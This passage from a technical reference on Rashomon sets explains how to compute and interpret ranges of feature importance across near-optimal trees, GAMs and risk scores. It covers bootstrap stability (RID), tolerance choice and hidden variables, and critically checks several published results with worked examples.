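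Xin and colleagues infer that the two bar features are the most important ones in every good tree. The ranges support this only if the lower ends of both features' ranges are above the upper end of every other feature's range. Suppose one feature's importance ranges from 2 to 5 and another's from 1 to 4. The first range is higher at both ends, but in a single tree the first feature could still have an importance of 2 and the second an importance of 4. With the full set in memory, a program can check the inference by comparing the features within each tree.

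If the set is too large to loop over, the analyst can estimate the range from a random sample of trees. A sample's range can be narrower than the true range but never wider. Xin and colleagues compared samples of 1%, 5% and 25% with the full set on four datasets, drawing each sample five times. A 25% sample was usually enough, and they report that even the smaller samples generally came close.

### Computing the range for additive models

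Zhong and colleagues use a different measure for GAMs, the average absolute height of a feature's steps, weighted by the share of cases in each bin:

importance = π₁|ω₁| + π₂|ω₂| + …

Here πₖ is the share of cases in bin k and ωₖ is the height of its step. In the invented diabetes model from the start of this reference, the glucose function is −1 or +1, so its importance is 1, and the age function is −0.5 or +0.5, so its importance is 0.5. This importance measures how far a feature moves the predicted score, whether or not that improves the predictions, so the values are not comparable with those for trees.

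To find the lower end of the range, the program minimizes the weighted sum of the absolute heights within the ellipsoid that approximates the Rashomon set. Zhong and colleagues call this a linear program, but the ellipsoid constraint is quadratic. The problem is still convex because absolute values are V-shaped, so it has no false minima and a solver can find the true minimum quickly.

The upper end is harder to find because a sum of absolute values can have several separate peaks. One peak may come from raising a step that is above zero, another from pushing the same step far below zero. A mixed-integer program can handle this by using a yes/no unknown for the sign of each step. The alternative is to try every pattern of signs. Once the signs are fixed, the sum is an ordinary weighted sum, so the formula from the section on GAMs gives its maximum over the ellipsoid:

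aᵀω_c + √(aᵀQ⁻¹a)

where ω_c is the centre, Q is the matrix of the ellipsoid and a lists the bin shares with their signs. The largest result over all patterns is the upper end.

The two-bin ellipse from the section on GAMs has its centre at (0.3, 0.1) and diagonal entries of 100 and 25 in Q. If the bins hold 80% and 20% of the cases, the sum at the centre with both signs positive is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the square root is √(0.64/100 + 0.04/25) = 0.09. These add up to 0.35, which is the maximum because the other three sign patterns give at most 0.31. The minimum is 0.26 − 0.09 = 0.17, since both heights are still positive at that point.

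The number of patterns doubles with each bin, so ten bins require 1,024 calculations. Running them all was still faster than the mixed-integer program. It took 2 seconds on average instead of 36 on the diabetes data, and 0.4 seconds instead of 30 on the FICO credit data.

With a tolerance of 1%, glucose had the highest lower and upper ends of any feature on the diabetes data. Zhong and colleagues conclude that it is the most important feature in every good GAM, which is medically plausible because doctors diagnose diabetes from glucose levels. As with the bar features, this conclusion requires the lower end for glucose to exceed the upper ends for all other features. It also applies to only one choice of steps, because the ellipsoid describes a single support. Body mass index and age also had high lower ends. On COMPAS, the lower end was slightly higher for prior offences than for age.

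The upper ends need more caution than the lower ones. Raising a whole shape function and lowering the intercept by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged but changes this measure of importance. Only the small penalty on step heights, which has a weight of 0.001, limits the shift. If the best objective were 0.5, a tolerance of 1% would leave a slack of 0.005, enough to shift a centred function by √(0.005 / 0.001) ≈ 2.2. If half the patients are in each glucose bin, the heights of −1 and +1 in the invented model would become 1.2 and 3.2, and the importance of glucose would rise from 1 to 2.2.

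Zhong and colleagues found that holding the other coefficients fixed lowered the upper ends of the ranges but hardly changed the lower ends. Such shifts could explain part of that difference, although other features' curves may also have been compensating. Requiring each function to average zero over the data would remove the problem. The solver could easily include this condition because it is linear.

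### What a pool of risk scores can prove

If a pool contains some but not all of the cards in the Rashomon set, the true range can extend below the pool's lowest value and above its highest. One good card without a feature is enough to show that the feature is dispensable, but an incomplete pool cannot show that a feature is necessary, because a card missing from the pool might not use it.

Of the 12 mammography cards that FasterRisk produced, at least one omits lobular shape and at least one omits spiculated margin, so neither feature is necessary for a good card. All 12 use irregular shape, but other good cards might not. An analyst could check by fitting an ordinary logistic regression to all the other features. Every card without irregular shape is a special case of such a regression, with rounded coefficients and fewer features, so none can have a lower loss than the best fit. If that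 loss is above the threshold, every good card must use irregular shape. Otherwise, the question remains open.

These conclusions also depend on a correct threshold, which FasterRisk cannot guarantee.

### How many trees a ranking needs

An analyst who only wants to rank the features may not need the whole set. Arslan and colleagues tested this with SORTD. They measured a feature's importance by removing it from the data, listing the best trees again and calculating the total rise in their objectives. The new trees can use other features as substitutes, whereas permutation importance tests a fixed model.

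For each of 29 datasets, they took the feature ranking from the best 10,000 trees as the reference and checked how well the single best tree and the best 100 trees reproduced it. They used a depth limit of 4 and a leaf penalty of 0.01, and resampled each dataset 20 times. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between whole rankings, is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.7 means about 85% of the pairs agree. The table gives six of the results.

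| Dataset | τ, best tree | τ, best 100 | Top five shared, best tree | Top five shared, best 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.42 | 0.88 | 3 | 4 |
| FICO credit risk | 0.13 | 0.79 | 2 | 4 |
| Bank marketing | −0.22 | 0.64 | 2 | 5 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3 | 5 |
| Expensive Restaurant | 0.79 | 0.79 | 4 | 3 |
| Hepatitis | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1 | 2 |

With 100 trees, at least four of the top five features matched on 26 of the 29 datasets, compared with 19 for the single best tree. The number of datasets with a τ of at least 0.7 rose from 5 to 17. The top-five figures are probably the share of the five features in common, which is how the table presents them. Arslan and colleagues describe them as a Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, but the published values are all multiples of 0.2, and two lists that share four of five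 features would have a Jaccard index of 0.67.

A hundred trees therefore identify the leading features fairly well, but not the order of the rest. On HTRU2, which has 57 yes/no features, the top five matched perfectly but the full rankings barely agreed, probably because many features hardly matter and their order is close to arbitrary. The test also provides little evidence about model class reliance, because the best 100 trees form a Rashomon set with a narrower tolerance, and their range of importance may be much narrower than that of the full set.

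### What separate ranges hide

Suppose two radiologists record the shape of each lesion and always agree, so the dataset contains the same feature twice, and suppose every good tree uses the shape. Some good trees use only the first radiologist's reading, and others use only the second's. The importance of each reading, measured as an increase in loss, therefore has a range that starts at zero. An analyst who looked at the two ranges separately might drop both features, and no good tree would remain.

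Shuffling the two columns together reveals the problem, because every good tree then gets worse. The definition of model class reliance allows this, since it covers groups of features as well as single ones. But the analyst has to know which groups to test, and 15 features form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three.

Binarization often creates features that can substitute for one another. The COMPAS data describe prior offences with four yes/no features (none, one, two or three, and more than three), and a tree can often replace a split on one of these with splits on the others. The lower end of each feature's importance range could therefore be low even if every good tree uses prior offences in some form.

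Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, examine how the importances of different features vary together across good models. They represent each good model as a point whose coordinates are the importance of every feature in that model, and call the set of all these points the *variable importance cloud*. A cloud with more than a few features can't be viewed all at once, so they plot each pair of features separately. If the points slope downwards, one feature tends to matter less when the other matters more, which suggests that the two are substitutes. An upward slope means that the two features tend to matter together.

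If shuffling shape raises the loss by 0.333 in the example with two radiologists, the trees that use one reading lie at (0.333, 0) or (0, 0.333). The separate ranges both run from 0 to 0.333, which would also allow a model at (0, 0), but the diagram shows that no good model is there. Pairwise diagrams have the same weakness when three variables are involved. If the dataset contained three identical readings, a tree could ignore any two of them, so the diagram for each pair would have a point at (0, 0).

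For linear regression with uncorrelated features, Dong and Rudin prove that the cloud is an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. If all variables are standardized and there is no penalty on the coefficients, the importance of a feature ranges over

2r² ± 2r · √(ε · L)

where r is the size of its correlation with the outcome, ε is the tolerance and L is the best model's loss. Take two features with correlations of 0.6 and 0.3. The best model then has a loss of 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.55, and with a tolerance of 5% the ranges are 0.52 to 0.92 and 0.08 to 0.28. The stronger feature has a range twice as wide, although every good model depends on it substantially. Width alone is therefore a poor sign of disagreement, and the position of the lower end matters more.

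When features are correlated, the cloud is not exactly an ellipsoid, but an ellipsoid approximates it well if the Rashomon set is small or the correlations are weak. Dong and Rudin also apply the idea to logistic regression, decision trees and an image classifier.

### Comparisons on which all good models agree

*Partial Order in Chaos* uses a stricter rule, ranking one feature above another only if the first is more important in every good model. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. The paper applies this rule to the explanation of a single prediction, where each feature receives a positive or negative share of the gap between that prediction and the average one.

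In one example, the outcome depends in the same way on two features, weakly on a third and not at all on a fourth. Five accurate neural networks were used to explain a prediction for which the first two features had equal values. The second feature ranked above the first in four of the networks and below it in the fifth, which was the second most accurate. Averaged over the five networks, the importance of the second feature was 4.65 and that of the first was 3.90, although the two play identical roles. The partial order places both above the third feature and does not rank one above the other. It omits the fourth because the sign of its contribution differs between networks.

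For additive regression, a program can check agreement across the whole Rashomon set instead of a few models. It finds the maximum, over the ellipsoid, of the importance of feature i minus the importance of feature j. If this maximum is zero or less, no model in the set ranks i above j. Because the program compares both features within the same model, it can find agreement even when their importance ranges overlap. For example, if the importance of i ranges from 1 to 4 and that of j from 2 to 5, j could be more important by 1 in every model.

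For the cheapest house in the price data discussed earlier, a low quality rating and a small ground floor were among the main reasons for the low price in all the good models. The lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best model, but the direction of this effect differed among the good models, so the partial order leaves it out.

Two choices made agreement more likely in this study. The researchers removed features strongly correlated with others, which also removed substitutes that good models could have disagreed about. They also chose the tolerance partly based on how many comparisons would hold, picking a point where a slightly wider tolerance should overturn few of them, but a much wider one could still overturn some.

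### Browsing the trees

Sometimes an analyst needs to see which trees produce a range of importance values. TimberTrek, an interactive viewer that Zijie Wang, Chudi Zhong and colleagues presented in 2022, displays thousands of sparse decision trees in one circular chart. The innermost ring shows the features used in the trees' first splits, and each further ring shows those used in the next splits. A user can follow a path outwards to find the trees that share it, filter trees by properties such as accuracy and depth, and open individual trees to compare them.

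When the minimum of a feature's importance range is low, an analyst can use such a viewer to look for trees without that feature and judge whether their other splits make sense. A set with billions of trees is too large to display this way, so the analyst has to filter or sample it first.

### Atypical models and duplicate trees

One objection to model class reliance is that a single unusual model can determine either end of the range. If a feature has an importance of about 3 in almost every good tree but 1 in one of them, the range starts at 1. The same tree could also prevent a partial order from ranking that feature above another, because the order requires all the good models to agree.

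Whether this is a defect depends on the question. One good model that does not use a patient's race, however unusual, is enough to show that good predictions do not require it. But an analyst cannot tell from the range how much good models typically depend on race, and a histogram of importance across the set is more useful for that.

The sampling results suggest that the extremes are often less isolated than the objection assumes. If only one tree came close to the lower end, a 25% sample would miss it three times out of four, and a 1% sample 99 times out of 100. On the four datasets that Xin and colleagues tested, such samples usually came close to the full range, so many trees must have had an importance near each end.

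For GAMs, the model at the upper end of the range always lies on the surface of the ellipsoid, where the loss is about as high as the threshold allows. Repeating the calculation with a smaller tolerance shows how much this matters. In the two-bin example, halving the slack narrows the range from 0.17–0.35 to 0.20–0.32. If the lower end of a feature's range rises well above zero after a small cut in the tolerance, only models with loss near the threshold can work without that feature.

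Averaging importance over the set avoids the extremes, but the result depends on how many trees represent each function. Suppose a feature has an importance of 1 in four trees that apply the same rule and 3 in one tree that applies another. The average is 1.4 over the five trees but 2 over the two rules. Duplicates do not affect the range in this way, because trees that always make the same predictions have the same permutation importance, or nearly the same if the measure includes the leaf penalty and the trees have different numbers of leaves.

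The average is not neutral even after duplicates are merged, because a measurement with 20 cut points can still produce many rules that differ only slightly, and together they outweigh a distinctive rule that has no close variants. Most members of a large Rashomon set also lie near the threshold, so an average mainly describes models that barely qualify. Critics make the same complaint about the extremes.

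## Whether the reported range would survive new data

A Rashomon set contains the models that fit one sample well. With a second sample from the same source, some models would leave the set, others would enter it, and the importance of each feature would change within every model. The range of a feature's importance therefore describes how much good models differ on the data at hand. It is not a confidence interval and does not show where its ends would lie on new data.

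Semenova and colleagues contrast the set computed from a sample with the "true" Rashomon set, which contains the models whose expected loss over the whole population is close to the lowest. Computing the true set would require data on the whole population, which nobody has.

The Rashomon set can change greatly from one sample to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from 124 cases in Monk 3, an artificial dataset. Each sample contained 124 cases drawn with replacement, so some cases appeared several times and others not at all. The number of models in the Rashomon set varied from ten to more than 10,000. In one sample, the importance of one feature (the rise in the error rate after shuffling its values) ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not need it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every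 good tree seemed to need it.

### Removing a few cases

For small changes to the data, the original set may already contain the answer. Suppose an analyst suspects that some records are wrong and wants to know which tree would be best without them. If K is the group of removed cases and |K| is their number, Xin and colleagues prove that the best tree for the remaining data belongs to the original set whenever

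ε ≥ 2|K| / (n · Obj(f₀))

If the analyst removes 10 of 1,000 cases and the best objective is 0.20, the tolerance must be at least 20 / 200 = 0.10.

The proof uses the fact that removing |K| cases changes any tree's objective by at most |K|/n. One tree can improve by that much while another gets worse by that much, so the new best tree's objective on the original data was at most 2|K|/n higher than the old best tree's. This bound covers the worst case, since the old best tree's objective rises by the full |K|/n only if the tree misclassifies every remaining case. In the worked example from the start of this reference, the best tree makes 170 errors, so its error rate can rise only from 17% to 170/990, or 17.2%. The same argument then shows that a tolerance of about 6% is enough.

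A second theorem covers near-optimal trees. The original set contains the entire Rashomon set of the reduced data, at a tolerance of ε′, if

ε ≥ ε′ + (2 + ε′) · |K| / (n · Obj(f₀))

With ε′ = 0.05 and the same figures as before, this is 15.25%. An analyst who has stored that wider set can remove any ten cases, recompute the objectives and identify the new set without another search.

Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the samples from the Expensive Restaurant coupon data, first from people who had often been to expensive restaurants and then from people with incomes of at least $12,500. Trees that did well on the full data usually did well on the reduced data too, although the best tree could change. The researchers conclude that good sparse trees are robust to shifts in the data, but this was a mild test, since removing 1% of the samples cannot change any tree's objective by more than about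 0.01.

The theorems are of little use for larger changes. To cover the removal of a quarter of the cases in the example, they would require a tolerance of 250% and a threshold of 0.70. Even a single leaf would meet that threshold, because it never scores worse than 0.51. An analyst has to recompute the set to learn how the range varies between samples.

### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

Donnelly and colleagues do this many times and combine the results into what they call the Rashomon Importance Distribution, or RID. For each feature, the method works as follows:

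1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data.
2. Compute the Rashomon set for that sample, with its own best objective and threshold.
3. Measure the feature's importance in every member of the set.
4. For each value k, find the share of members in which the importance is k or less.
5. Repeat this for B samples and average the shares.

In symbols, with R_b for the set from sample b,

RID(k) = (1/B) · Σ_b (members of R_b with importance ≤ k) / (members of R_b)

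Suppose three samples give sets of 10, 10,000 and 100 trees, and the feature has no importance in 2, 5,000 and 0 of them. RID averages the shares, which are 20%, 50% and 0%, and so puts 23% of its weight on zero importance. Pooling all the trees would give 49%, because nearly all of them come from the largest set. An analyst can use the resulting distribution to find a median, a range for the middle half of the values, or the probability that the importance is above zero.

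Within each set, every tree still counts equally, so duplicate trees distort the result as they distort any average. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) point out in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* that counting trees favours complicated rules, because more trees can represent a complicated partition of the data than a simple one. Their method, which chooses the cases that people should label next, keeps one tree for each pattern of predictions.

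**What the theorems guarantee.** To estimate RID(k) to within t with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least

B = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this gives 738 bootstrap samples. Donnelly and colleagues say that 471 samples give an error of 0.075 with 90% confidence, but by their formula 267 are enough for that, and 471 give 99% confidence at the same error. The guarantee covers only the error from using B bootstrap samples instead of infinitely many from the same dataset, not how well the dataset represents the population.

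A second theorem links RID to the process that generated the data, but it requires the strong assumption that models that match the true process in loss also match it in how much they depend on each feature. Donnelly and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models and GAMs when importance is measured by coefficients, the true process belongs to the model class, and the data are unlimited. They do not prove it for sparse trees. The assumption fails when features are interchangeable, as with the two radiologists who always record the same shape. If the outcome depends on the first radiologist's reading, a tree that uses only the second's predicts equally well but gives the first no importance.

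Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four simulated processes with known relevant features. RID separated relevant from irrelevant features perfectly, but so did the variable importance cloud and three measures based on random forests.

A harder test measured how often a range computed from one dataset contained the true process's importance values on 500 new datasets. For each method, the range was the middle half of the values, extended on each side by 1.5 times its width. The next table compares RID with the cloud from a single Rashomon set. Each entry gives the lowest and highest share of new values inside the range as the tolerance varied by a quarter in either direction.

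| Process | Training cases | RID | Single Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1,000 | 90.4–90.6% | 83.4–89.6% |
| Friedman | 200 | 87.2–88.8% | 60.5–75.6% |
| Monk 1 (no noise) | 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Monk 3 | 124 | 99.4–99.9% | 75.3–79.2% |

RID did better on every process with noise and depended less on the tolerance. Its ranges were about as wide as the other methods' ranges, so width does not explain the result.

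Donnelly and colleagues also generated 50 separate datasets from each process and, for each dataset, computed model class reliance, the full range of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set. On the three noisy processes, at least one feature had ranges from different datasets that did not overlap. Two teams could therefore study the same process, enumerate their sets perfectly and publish incompatible ranges. The ranges from RID always overlapped.

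Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes and chromatin patterns that predict whether an infected cell contains a lot of HIV RNA, using 14,614 cells, 100 features and 738 bootstrap samples. The gene LINC00486, which no earlier work had connected with HIV, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. They call this strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, but their other figures contradict that. Although most good trees use the gene, its range of importance included zero in 96.2% of the samples, so in each of those samples at least one good tree gained nothing from it.

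RID is slow because it enumerates a new Rashomon set for every bootstrap sample. With all 100 features and 14,742 cells, each sample took about 52 minutes, so 738 samples would take 27 days on one machine or 16 hours on 40. Halving the number of features reduced the time per sample to about 7 minutes. Faster enumeration, such as SORTD's, should make resampling more practical.

### Choosing the tolerance

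Sometimes the tolerance is a practical choice. A hospital might ask which models do about as well as the flowchart its emergency room already uses (an example from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*) and decide how much accuracy it would give up for a simpler model. But if the set is meant to include the model that performs best in the population, the tolerance has to allow for sampling error.

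A tolerance of 5% can be too narrow for a small dataset even if it is ample for a large one. Suppose two trees of the same size are equally accurate in the population but disagree on 10% of cases. In a sample of 1,000, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of √(0.10 / 1,000) = 0.01. If the best objective is 0.20, a 5% tolerance also allows a difference of 0.01, so each tree has about a 16% chance of falling too far behind the other to enter the Rashomon set. The real risk is greater, because a tree is compared with the best of many trees in the sample, whose score is partly due to luck. With 10,000 cases, the chance for the two trees falls below 0.1%.

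Fisher, Rudin and Dominici derive a margin with a guarantee. To bound one end of the population's range with probability 1 − δ, the analyst adds

2B · √( ln(3/δ) / (2n) )

to the additive tolerance, where B is the most by which a model's loss on one case can differ from that of a reference model chosen in advance. For classification errors, B is 1. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.09 for 1,000 cases and 0.028 for the 10,459 cases in the FICO data. It takes about 82,000 cases to bring it down to 0.01. The analyst must also widen the range itself to allow for error in the measured importances. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici consider the resulting intervals impractically wide. They use the theorem only to argue that the sample's range is a sensible estimate, and rely on bootstrap samples to show its variability.

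In the worked example, a margin of 0.09 would make the range useless. It would admit the single leaf, whose objective of 0.22 is only 0.02 above the best tree's. The leaf uses no features, so every feature's range would extend down to no importance, making every feature look dispensable. Admitting more trees can raise the upper ends of the ranges but never lower them, so with a wide enough tolerance many features would also look potentially crucial.

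An analyst can report the tolerance at which a feature is no longer needed, instead of defending one tolerance. Finding it takes only one extra search, for the best tree without the feature. If that tree has an objective of 0.23 and the best tree overall has 0.20, every tree in the Rashomon set uses the feature at any tolerance below 15%. The analyst can then compare the gap of 0.03 with its standard error.

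Held-out data provide another check on the tolerance, which is too wide if models near the threshold do clearly worse than the best model on cases not used in the search. Zhong and colleagues' GAMs for COMPAS failed this check at a tolerance of 10%. Held-out data are less reliable for picking individual models from a large set, since some of the thousands of candidates will do well by luck. Luck also affects the ends of the range. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici note that the model with the highest importance may be overfitted, or may be the one whose importance is most overestimated in the sample. They show that restricting the complexity of the model class limits both errors.

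In their test of feature rankings, Arslan and colleagues chose a tolerance for each bootstrap sample that gave a set of at least 10,000 trees, rather than fixing one tolerance throughout. This prevents the collapse to ten models seen on Monk 3. But the tolerance needed to reach that count varies widely between datasets, so the standard a tree must meet to be included can also differ greatly.

Statistical inference about the set itself is at an early stage. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, study linear regressions that add features in a fixed order, so that p features give only p models. The expected error of the model with the first m features is

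m · σ²/n + Σ_{j>m} θⱼ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and θⱼ² is what feature j would add to the explained signal. Each extra feature therefore costs σ²/n in estimation error and removes one θⱼ². Cui and Yang define the Rashomon set by these expected errors, not by the fit to the sample. If the noise is normally distributed, they can construct confidence sets for which models belong and for how many there are. Sparse trees do not form a short ordered list like this, so the results do not carry over to them directly.

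### Variables that nobody measured

Importance also depends on which features the dataset contains. In the FICO data, the percentage of a person's credit accounts that carry a balance looks important when it is the only feature in the model, but its importance range includes zero when more features are added. Adding a feature that the dataset lacks could have the same effect on the features that still look important.

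*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) extends the range to allow for variables that were not recorded. Suppose default depends on income, which the lender did not record, and that one tree predicts default for people with high incomes and another for people with low incomes. Each tree makes mistakes when applied to everyone. But if neither has an overall error rate above 0.32, a Rashomon set with a threshold of 0.32 contains both, and the analyst can compute the set without knowing anyone's income.

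Their method, UNIVERSE, starts from this threshold and adds two allowances. The first is for sampling error:

√( ln(C/δ) / (2n) )

where C is an upper limit on the number of models in the population's set. With a million models, 10,000 cases and 90% confidence, it comes to 0.028. The second allowance is the largest penalty that any model can have, because the theory counts errors alone while TreeFARMS needs a penalty. For trees with up to eight leaves at 0.01 each, this adds 0.08, however large the sample. UNIVERSE then widens the range of importance at both ends, first for error in measuring importance and then for differences in a feature's importance between the hidden groups.

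Donnelly and colleagues prove that the enlarged set contains the population's set with the chosen probability. They also state that the enlarged set eventually contains only models from the population's set. As printed, this cannot hold in general, because a model whose population objective is just above the original threshold will usually fall below the raised one.

The researchers tested the method by building datasets with a known hidden variable from four real datasets and drawing samples of 100 to 500,000 cases. Rashomon sets built without the allowances left out necessary models at every sample size, while the full method's range contained the true importance more often than its 80% target. However, the researchers gave the method the true error limit and the true difference between groups. A real analyst has to guess both, and can't confirm the guesses by collecting more data on the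 recorded features.

The method is therefore most useful for asking how strong a hidden variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the FICO data, every near-optimal tree depends on the External Risk Estimate, a credit score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best tree has an error rate of 0.29, but if the analyst allows for hidden groups whose trees have error rates up to 0.32, the range for this score reaches zero. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the score. The result shows only that this is consistent with the data, since no one has identified such features.

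### What resampling cannot repair

Bootstrap samples have the same faults as the data they come from. If no model in the class predicts well, each new Rashomon set will consist of poor models, and even a stable range will only describe poor models. The COMPAS labels record rearrest, not reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest some people than others for the same behaviour, every bootstrap sample contains that bias, and a feature can be important because it predicts police attention.

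Resampling also assumes that new data would be collected in the same way as the old. The HIV cells came from only two donors. Resampling them shows how much the results vary among cells from these two people, but a replication would use cells from others, and the differences between people could be larger. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their intensive-care scores at other hospitals.

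Even a range that held up in every new sample would describe prediction, not causation. One of those intensive-care scores gives patients on ventilators a higher predicted risk of death because doctors ventilate the sickest patients, and taking the ventilator away would not make them safer. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici show that the importance of a yes/no feature can be written as a function of its causal effects on different kinds of people, but this requires the usual conditions for causal inference, above all that no unmeasured factor influences both the feature and the outcome. A Rashomon set cannot establish that condition, because all its models learn from the same recorded features. For LINC00486, the next step is a laboratory experiment that alters the gene and measures the virus. Donnelly and colleagues estimate that such experiments cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor, and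 they offer RID as a way to decide which genes to test first.
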